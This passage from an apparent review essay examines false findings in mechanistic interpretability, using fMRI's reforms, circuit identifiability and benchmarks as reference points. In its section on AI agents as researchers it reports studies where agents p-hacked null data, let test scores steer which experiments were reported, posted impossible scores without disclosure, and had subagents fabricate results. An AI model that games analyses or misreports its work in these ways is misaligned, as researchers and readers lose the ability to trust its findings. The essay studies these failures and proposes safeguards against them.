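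However, many of Mahale's circuits may not do the task. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on size. If a correct answer means preferring the right one of two names, 51% is about chance, and two circuits performing at chance will succeed on different prompts. Mahale used EAP and related methods, which score edges separately and can select edges that do not connect into a working circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG the same number of edges as their own circuits, it recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC.

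Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, so poor circuits cannot fully explain the low agreement. Even Mahale's most accurate circuits made their mistakes on different prompts. These circuits may use different mechanisms, or the different ways of replacing excluded edges may disrupt different prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' measure of agreement also needs correcting for chance. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The study's tests with shared edges and inserted states are better evidence for a common mechanism. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one compared circuits that mostly worked and the other included many that did not.

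### Two pathways to the same output

A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how several circuits can be equally faithful. An input X is either 0 or 1, and two internal components, A and B, each copy it. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. An analyst tests a circuit by setting every component outside it to 0. Changing an excluded component then has no effect on the circuit's prediction.

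| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns show the usual test of faithfulness, which three circuits pass perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components, which is the only complete account, and leaves the other two tied. A and B play identical roles, so no reasonable preference for simplicity can break the tie. More prompts can't either, because X has only two values and the analyst has already tried both.

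The last two columns distinguish the candidates. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes the full model's output to 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. If at least one candidate reproduces the model exactly, further interventions can only shorten the list of candidates that fit.

The example also shows why small details can determine which circuit a search finds. When X is 1, removing either A or B alone changes nothing because the other still carries the signal. A search that removes components one at a time will therefore discard whichever of the two it tests first and keep the other. A method that scores each component by the effect of removing it alone would rate both as unimportant. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small create a similar problem for anyone who removes only the regular name movers.

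Interventions are not always conclusive in practice, because a second pathway in a large network may be active only on certain prompts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal it. Méloux and colleagues, whose identifiability study found 85 perfect circuits in a tiny XOR network, also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and searching for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activity with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm.

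The team tested only two algorithms for XOR, and the same network passed the tests perfectly for both, with several possible locations for each. XOR can be computed by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. These methods have different intermediate steps, and the experiments could not determine which steps the network takes.

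### Disagreements that imply an error

In the identifiability study, two explanations are incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard, many circuits that differ are still compatible. Circuits for two sentence templates can each be correct for their own template. Accounts of the attention heads and of the MLP layers can both be correct parts of a larger explanation, but an analyst would be wrong to present either one as the explanation of the whole task.

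The wording of a claim matters just as much. In the two-pathway network, "A is enough to produce the output" and "B is enough to produce the output" are both true. "The output depends on A and not on B" is false, and so is "removing A will change the output". An analyst who has found a perfectly faithful circuit containing only A has evidence that A is enough, but none for either of the false claims. If two analysts predict different results from the same intervention, at least one is wrong, and they can run the experiment to find out who.

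A circuit that cannot do the task is a simpler case. If an analyst claims that a set of edges is sufficient but the edges get most prompts wrong, the claim is false even if other analysts found the same edges. Several of Méloux and colleagues' circuits for IOI fail this way, and many of Mahale's smallest circuits probably do too.

The conflicting statements about early and late layers in Mahale's grid could be a mix of partial truths and errors. In Wang and colleagues' account, the name movers that matter most are in the tenth and eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and they depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. A small circuit might contain mostly name movers, while a larger one might include more of the earlier heads. "This circuit lies mainly in late layers" can then be a true description of the edges that one analyst selected. But "the model does this task mainly in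 its late layers" is a claim about the model, and it is incompatible with the same claim about early layers. If all 7,561 statements in the grid are claims about the model, at least 52% of them are false, because no location accounts for more than 48%.

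## AI agents as interpretability researchers

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs code or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. With interpretability tools, an agent can propose a mechanism, test it and write up the result without help. Because such a project takes very little effort to start, one person can test thousands of hypotheses and report only one.

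Suppose an agent tests 2,000 independent hypotheses, all false, and its user reports only the one with the smallest p-value. That p-value will be about 0.0005 on average, which looks like strong evidence. It is 20 times the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.000025, but a reader who doesn't know how many tests the agent ran can't apply that correction.

### Explaining six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce the work of human experts. For each of six published circuit analyses, including indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the agent received the list of components in the circuit and only had to explain what each one does.

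The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could see where an attention head attends, patch in activity from another prompt, and translate the model's internal state into the tokens it makes most likely. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Claude then grouped components with similar explanations.

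A second model, GPT-5, judged each explanation by matching it to one of the published descriptions. By this measure the agent looked competitive with the experts, though it rarely agreed with them completely. The test was fairly lenient, because each circuit had only two to seven descriptions to choose from. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered at once, did about as well. Either the agent's extra experiments did not improve its explanations, or the score was too crude to show the improvement.

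Some of the agreement may have come from memorised results. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without showing it any data, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5 also recalled some of the published findings. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect recall. In another task, Claude did not acknowledge knowing the published study but could still guess an algorithm similar to the published one.

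To find out how much Claude relied on the data, the team mixed the IOI results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain Claude's accuracy. Below 70% noise, Claude may have recognised the real pattern or filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

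An agent's confirmation of a famous circuit is weak evidence, because the agent may be repeating what it learned from the original paper in training. Ten users who run the same model may all get the same memorized answer.

The published explanations were not always reliable either. Earlier research had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably much more often than it would be for a head with no such tendency, so the label has some basis, but predictions based on it would be wrong in most cases.

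Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five tasks, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones averaged between −0.28 and −0.18.

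The agent's scores varied widely from run to run. On an acronym-completion task, its groupings averaged −0.02, but the best scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16. A user who kept only that run could claim to have beaten the experts. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose between runs, which is sensible if the user then measures the chosen grouping again on new prompts.

### Choosing one feature from 131,072

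In each task of *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as cats or the Portuguese language, among the 131,072 features in a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes its own test texts, checks which features respond to them and submits one feature. The benchmark has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, because three concepts appear at two layers.

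The submitted feature's overall score is the average of three scores. Prominence compares the feature's rank among all the features active on texts about the concept with that of a feature chosen by experts. Selectivity is 100 × (2A − 1), where A is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does. Steering measures how much more the model writes about the concept, or in the language, when the evaluators turn the feature up.

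| | Overall | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choices | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
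| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity but scored only about half as high on steering. The comparison favours the experts in two ways. Tan and colleagues had used the evaluation texts to check most of the expert features before adopting them, so the experts' 98.9 for selectivity is partly circular, whereas the agents never saw those texts. The agents also could not test steering during the search, because their tool reported only activity. The steering gap still indicates what happens when people infer a causal role from activity alone, as many users of public dictionaries do.

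Agents also misread their own measurements. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Portuguese sentence and translated it into Spanish and English, which is a good test. The feature it chose was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. Turning the feature up produced no Portuguese.

The same model reasoned well from the same kind of evidence in the cat task. It rejected a candidate feature that responded more strongly to the phrase "Copycat killer" (44.00) than to sentences about real cats (32.92), concluding that the feature detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal. So a lack of ability doesn't fully explain the mistakes, and a user can't assume that an agent that designed a careful control also took the result into account.

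Opus 5 measured about 80 candidate features per task, while Sonnet 5 measured about 14 and got nearly the same overall score. Someone who sees only the submitted feature can't tell how many others the agent looked at.

### How often agents report selectively

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems that take machine learning research from an idea to a finished paper. Both systems run several experiments and score them to decide which to develop or report. That choice should not depend on the test data.

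For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues selected five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices before and after the reversal.

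| | Chose the best on training and validation | Chose the worst on training and validation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Each row covers 200 trials. Test scores influenced both systems, and AI Scientist v2 followed them about half the time even when all the other evidence pointed the opposite way.

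In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%. AI Scientist v2 reported scores above that limit in 5 of 20 runs, including three of 100%. It had often used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites this work as evidence that AI research systems p-hack "frequently and without human direction". That is somewhat stronger than the evidence, because Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately chose flattering metrics. The bias they measured came from letting the scoring step see the test results, though the number in the final paper is inflated either way. The systems also ran on older models, including OpenAI's o3-mini.

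Much newer models did worse on a more direct test. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a 2,000-person trial of an employment programme that had no effect on anything. They told agents that a team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them explore the data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. GPT-6-Luna did so on 97 of 99 datasets, although the instructions asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

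The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. An agent that tested all 18 measures and reported the lowest p-value would get one below 0.05 about 60% of the time, or less often if the outcomes were correlated. Opus 5.5's rate is consistent with a search of that size. Luna must have searched further, for example by trying subgroups or different control variables.

Luna's code was correct. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran its programs on new data that contained no real effect, they gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as they should. The false positives came entirely from the choice of which analysis to report, so a reviewer who checked the code would have found no error.

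Agents seem to object to p-hacking when a user asks for it openly. Asher and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex data from four published studies that had found no effect. Both models refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. But an honest, busy user might well ask only for a compelling finding.

Results like these can go out of date quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues told agents to adopt a view on immigration before analysing immigration's effect on support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. But GPT-6-Luna is also the model that found something in 97 of 99 empty datasets, so a model that resists one kind of bias may not resist another.

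No one seems to have made an equivalent measurement for interpretability agents. An agent asked to find an interesting circuit has at least as much freedom as the employment data allowed, and there is often no p-value to correct afterwards.

### Two open-ended research projects

Agents can also produce unsupported claims by giving up too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agent had six days per project, $3,000 for model use and separate computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what it wrote.

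The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, and the reviewers thought its first hypotheses were reasonable. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets and quickly abandoned most of them. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, it dropped six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of this kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that inference "a huge leap". Anyone who accepted the paper's conclusion would have considered the question settled after six weak tests.

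The agents had access to AI reviewers. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, though it used real data, whereas the first attempt had relied mostly on artificial changes.

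Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subagents had made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. This surprised many of the team's collaborators, since 7 of 11 had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking. These agents may have behaved differently from Luna because they had a question to answer and could report a negative result. However, the reviewer of the persona paper thought its results clearly reflected choices made after the fact, which an agent can make without hiding anything.

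Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a related finding from the research group Epoch AI that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even when they could keep notes on what they had learned.

### Logs, replays and null models

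Agents could also make research easier to check, because their software can record every analysis they run. In one of Gunsilius and colleagues' examples, Luna looked for a compelling finding about immigration and welfare. The log shows that Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes, described the extra ones as a "breadth check", and then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". A reader who saw only the reported result, with its p-value of 0.0123, could not have known this.

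Luo and colleagues tested how much logs help a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detect four kinds of fault in research projects. Half of the projects contained the fault in question. From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Checking a log also can't reveal that a user selected one run from several if the user deleted the other logs.

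Gunsilius and colleagues went further and used the agent itself to correct the p-value. They drew random subsamples of the data, ran the chosen analysis on each and separated the subsamples where its p-value was at least as small as the reported one from the rest. They then gave each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent and counted how often it chose the same analysis. If u is the reported p-value, a is the share of copies that chose the analysis when it looked favourable and b is the share that chose it when it did not, then

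corrected p = (u × a) / (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

For the immigration result, 79 of 500 copies chose the same analysis in the favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 in the others, so the correction raises the p-value from 0.0123 to about 0.03. If the agent had ignored the results, the two shares would be equal and the p-value would not change. On the employment data, the correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

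Getting that rate took 640 fresh runs per finding. With 240 runs, the corrected test detected a real effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. An interpretability analyst could apply the method by drawing subsamples of prompts, but only for claims that have a p-value. The agent would also have to choose the same analysis fairly often, which may not happen when it has 131,072 features to choose from. The method corrects only for the agent's choices, so the correction no longer holds if the user reads a disappointing result and rewrites the request.

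Agents are well suited to running null-model tests because a fresh copy can repeat an investigation without remembering the last one. At Haklay and colleagues' average of 14.2 tool calls per component, repeating the work on 19 networks with random weights would take about 270 calls per component. However, the agent might notice something odd. In Gunsilius and colleagues' first attempts, agents noticed that the subsamples did not match the written description of the data and spent part of their time trying to explain why.

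Replication is becoming easier too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on 54 published papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the reproduction tasks correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1%. But only new data would have exposed Luna's false positives, and in interpretability that usually means new prompts.

Haklay and colleagues' agent wrote new prompts without being asked. For example, to test whether one attention head in the IOI circuit responds only to acts of giving, it wrote a sentence in which one person talks to another in a park. An agent may have memorised the claim it is checking, so a sceptic should look first at its measurements on the new prompts and then at its written verdict.

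## What brain imaging changed, and what interpretability has taken up

Brain imaging researchers responded to their field's false findings with better reporting, shared data, preregistration and larger samples. Most of these reforms have plausible benefits, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few. Interpretability researchers have begun to propose similar reforms, some of which cost far less when studying a network than when scanning people.

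### The reforms and the errors they target

*Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008) was an early step. It provided a checklist because papers often left out details that another laboratory would need to repeat the work. In 2016 COBIDAS, a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, issued a much longer checklist. *Scanning the horizon* (Poldrack, Baker and colleagues, 2017) then set out a full programme of reform. Its authors included Vul, Nichols and Poline, who had argued on opposite sides about circular analysis eight years earlier.

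| Reform | What it involves | Main error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting checklists (COBIDAS) | Researchers describe every step of the analysis | Undisclosed choices |
| BIDS, the Brain Imaging Data Structure | Everyone names and arranges scan files in the same way | Mistakes in handling other people's data |
| OpenNeuro and NeuroVault | Public archives hold raw scans (OpenNeuro) and finished statistical maps (NeuroVault) | Findings that nobody can recheck |
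| fMRIPrep | One program prepares scans for analysis | Differences between laboratories in the early steps |
| Preregistration | Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data | Choosing an analysis by its result |
| Registered reports | A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the result | Choosing by result, and unpublished negative results |
| Larger samples | Researchers scan more people or pool their data | Missed and exaggerated effects |

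Eklund and colleagues could expose the faulty cluster tests only because laboratories had begun to share their scans through the archives. Seaman (2019) adds in *Transparency and Reproducibility in the Neuroimaging of Aging* that BIDS lets researchers process any dataset with standard scripts, and that NeuroVault lets them combine results quickly.

fMRIPrep removes some of the differences between laboratories, but an error in it would affect everyone who uses it, as the errors in SPM, FSL and AFNI did. Poldrack and colleagues decided against recommending one workflow for all studies. Many of the field's most interesting findings came from new methods, and there is direct evidence that different studies need different workflows. They wanted researchers to stay free to choose, provided that they label exploratory analyses as such and, ideally, check the results on separate data.

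Poldrack and colleagues also described a kind of circular reasoning that is easy to overlook, which they call SHARKing, for "selecting hypothesized areas after results are known". A researcher sees an effect in some brain region, then justifies looking there by citing an earlier paper that linked the region to the task. The researcher chose the region because of the data, but the citation makes the choice look independent of them. An interpretability researcher would do the same by finding an attention head with a large effect and then citing one of the many papers that describe a role for such heads.

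### Larger samples

Button, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013) argued in *Power failure* that most neuroscience studies are too small. Small studies have low statistical power, which makes them likely to miss a real effect. Low power also makes a positive result less likely to be true and exaggerates the effects that reach significance. The median power across 49 meta-analyses was 21%. For 461 studies of brain volume, it was 8%, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

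By Ioannidis's formula, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones and a 5% false positive rate, 62% of positive findings are true at 80% power, 30% at 21% power, and 14% at 8% power. However, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) found in *Power-up* that the 730 studies behind the 21% median fall into several groups with different levels of power, so a single median is a poor guide to any one area of neuroscience.

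Poldrack and colleagues examined the sample sizes of 1,131 fMRI studies. The typical study had about 10 people in the 1990s, according to Discover Magazine's summary of their data, and 28.5 in 2015. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.75 standard deviations. Real effects are often smaller. When 186 people performed a gambling task, only 10% of the voxels in the relevant regions showed an effect above 0.5. Having the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 takes (0.75/0.5)² = 2.25 times as many people, or about 64, because the strength of the evidence grows with the effect size times the square root of the number of people.

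Studies that relate differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health need far more participants. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In the main dataset, they correlated brain measures with 41 characteristics, including cognitive ability. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in separate data was 0.16.

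Marek and colleagues then drew small samples from the large ones to see what an ordinary laboratory would find. With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval extended about 0.52 either side of the true correlation, so two honest teams could find strong correlations in opposite directions. One result that Vul and colleagues had questioned was a correlation of 0.88 in 13 people. It concerned a different measure, so the later findings do not refute it directly, but they make it look even less likely to be accurate.

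Marek and colleagues counted a result as replicated if it was significant in the same direction in two samples of equal size. This happened about 5% of the time in samples smaller than 500 and 25% of the time in samples of 1,964. Both samples have to detect the effect, so the replication rate is roughly the square of the power, and 25% corresponds to a power of 0.5. Correcting for multiple tests made replication less likely, because in small samples only the most exaggerated correlations pass a strict threshold. A study needs about 2,200 people to detect the strongest 1% of associations with 80% power, or about 9,500 if it corrects for multiple tests. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, so scanning 9,500 people for an hour each would cost about $9.5 million.

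Other researchers have questioned how general these numbers are. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argued that methods that combine signals from across the brain need fewer people. Marek's team published a reply. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) reported that better study design also raises replicability. In *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) examined a bias in estimating replicability from the data themselves, as Marek's team had done.

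Marek and colleagues did not claim that all brain imaging needs thousands of people. Effects are larger in studies of brain damage, interventions and changes within one person. Most circuit research resembles these studies, because the analyst intervenes on a single system and can see large effects with a modest number of prompts. The warning about small samples applies to weak correlations, such as those between a dictionary's features and some property of the text.

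Ordinary laboratories may not have followed the advice very far. The median study on OpenNeuro had 23 people in September 2021, no higher than the median Poldrack and colleagues found for 2015, although an archive may not be typical of published work. The growth has been among large studies. Poldrack and colleagues counted 8 studies with more than 100 people in 2012 and 17 in 2015, and a few consortia have since scanned thousands or tens of thousands.

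### Evidence that the other reforms worked

Statistical thresholds have clearly improved. Within about a decade, the share of fMRI papers with no correction for multiple tests fell from roughly 40% to perhaps 5%. The two surveys behind these figures did not count exactly the same thing, and they do not show whether checklists, reviewers or the dead salmon study caused the improvement. Researchers were slower to abandon FSL's lenient default for cluster tests.

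The best evidence on registered reports comes from psychology. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a large replication project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did, with effects about half as large. It also cites several studies as early evidence that preregistration reduces this bias toward significant results. One of them, by Scheel and colleagues (2021), compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

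Researchers who tested honestly and published every result would be unlikely to find support for 96% of their hypotheses. Even if every hypothesis were true, tests with a power of 80% would support only 80% of them. But the gap of 52 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because authors chose which format to use. A researcher who expects a negative result has more to gain from a guarantee of publication, so registered reports may attract doubtful hypotheses. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of this choice, a journal would have to assign studies to the two formats at random.

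There seem to be no comparable figures for COBIDAS, BIDS or fMRIPrep. *A Practical Guide for Improving Transparency and Reproducibility in Neuroimaging Research* (Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2016) gave good reasons to share data and code, and two Nature journals promised their support in *Fostering reproducible fMRI research* (2017). Neither paper is evidence that fewer published findings are false.

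### What an interpretability paper should report

The closest thing to a reporting checklist in interpretability comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about a network, such as "What would the output be if this head were switched off?" Researchers should say which questions they want to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

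L(e) = the average, over the chosen questions, of the gap between the network's answer and e's answer

A paper should report this error for its best explanation, with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with null models. It should also say whether other explanations do equally well, and if so report all of them.

The small network in which A and B each pass along the input X shows why the choice of questions matters. The table gives the error of each of the four candidate circuits, counting each wrong answer as 1.

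| Questions asked | A and B | A only | B only | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1; X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus X = 0 with A set to 1, and X = 0 with B set to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Only the extra questions distinguish between the three circuits. The first two would not, however often they were repeated, so more data, the remedy that brain imaging needed most, does not help here. Méloux and colleagues point out that dropping questions can never help to single out a perfect explanation, because every explanation that answers all the questions also answers those that remain.

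Researchers can also add null models with little extra computation. Several kinds need no retraining and at most one extra run of the network, such as rotating the activity at one layer in a random direction, resetting the weights of one block or shuffling the labels. The exception is any method that requires a new sparse autoencoder for each null network, since training one can take half a day. Repeating an experiment exactly also takes little computation, whereas repeating a brain scan costs another $1,000 an hour and the person's brain will not be in the same state.

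Nobody appears to have surveyed how many interpretability papers report these things, so we do not yet know whether the advice has had any effect.

### Reviewing and replicating in public

Lan and colleagues think the field also needs a place for results too small for a paper. They propose a website where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, and debate guidelines with links to the evidence. Software would track which claims depend on which others, and would warn everyone following a claim if an assumption behind it turned out to be false.

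Such results already exist, but they are hard to find. In a web forum comment, a researcher described retesting the indirect object identification circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original score gap between the two names. A newcomer who reads only the original paper will see the figure of 87% and may never learn of the comment.

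Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that decides whether a patient's symptoms are urgent. The researchers in the example patch components of the model and report how much each one raises the probability of the word "urgent". The auditors reproduce these results, but when they measure the gap between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", they find that several components have no effect on it.

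For example, suppose the scores are 2 for "urgent", 1 for "non-urgent" and 3 for some irrelevant word. The probability of each word is proportional to e raised to its score, so "urgent" has a probability of 24%. If patching a component lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to 67%, although its score is still only 1 higher than that of "non-urgent". Rerunning the study's code would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

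Their real example is the conflict between the two peer-reviewed accounts of networks that combine permutations, which they blame on inconsistent methods. A public platform might have drawn attention to the conflict sooner, but it probably could not have resolved it. The third team had to work out a new account of the networks, which no checklist would have produced.

The platform does not exist yet. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need active users, whom they have yet to attract, and that researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. They hope that public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications would help.

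Software for replication is further along. In April 2026 Lin and colleagues publicised MechInterp-Replication, which Zach Goldfine built while learning interpretability from an online course. The software can run on a laptop. The user asks a coding agent to replicate a named paper on a chosen model and submit the results to a shared collection. Goldfine's first draft replication applied the methods of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts to six open models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Neuronpedia plans to list such replications in its public index.

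Replicating a finding on six other models tests whether it generalizes. If the replication fails, the original claim could still be true, because the other models may work differently. A successful replication could result from the original method's bias, repeated on all six models. The harness will be more useful for catching false claims if its users also run the method on networks with random weights and, where the original model's weights are public, on that model with new prompts.

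### Benchmarks and thresholds fixed in advance

Shared benchmarks can test the methods themselves. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, ranks methods for finding circuits and for locating variables inside a model. It uses standard tasks and measures, and keeps some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it. InterpBench provides 86 partly artificial transformers whose circuits are known, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right one. Brain imaging researchers have only simulated data for this kind of check, because nobody can build a brain with a known mechanism. There is little reason to trust a method that fails on planted circuits, though a method that passes might still fail on circuits that a model developed in ordinary training.

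Researchers can also set a numerical standard before analysing a model, so that they cannot quietly weaken their claim if the explanation fails. McCann (2026) tried this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, with a transformer of about 104,000 weights that tracks nested brackets. The explanation had to match the model's outputs and weights, and predict the effects of patching and removing components with a correlation above 0.99.

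The thresholds stayed fixed, but McCann changed what they applied to. The original plan was to write out an algorithm and compile it into a network for comparison. McCann instead built the description from the trained network's own weights, so the weights matched perfectly by construction. The planned method predicted the effects of patching poorly, with correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. Its replacement, integrated gradients, passed easily because it equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity. The only test that could still fail did fail, with an error 1.74 times the limit.

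McCann discloses all of this and tells readers not to count the automatic passes as evidence. When McCann used one network's description to predict effects in separately trained networks, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This failure led to the paper's main finding, that separately trained networks represent the same information in rotated coordinates. The thresholds were therefore useful mainly when an explanation failed them. Before setting a threshold, a researcher could check that a deliberately wrong explanation would fail it.

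### Registering a plan for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration protects a brain imaging study because the researchers cannot analyse scans they haven't taken yet. But most models interpretability researchers study are already public, so an analyst can try a hundred versions of an experiment in private, keep the one that works and register it as the plan.

Vaccaro discusses this problem for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, where it is equally serious. To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

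Some economists see little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, since cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This depends on their honesty, as Vaccaro admits, but making a false statement in a public record is riskier than staying silent. Researchers can also register a set of specifications and promise to report them all, as Mahale did for the indirect object identification circuit. Private trials then do less damage because researchers can't pick a single result to report.

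Thomas and colleagues offer a stronger safeguard. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune the experiment to that model because it doesn't exist yet. For the companies in their study, the average wait for a new model would have been 14.5 days.

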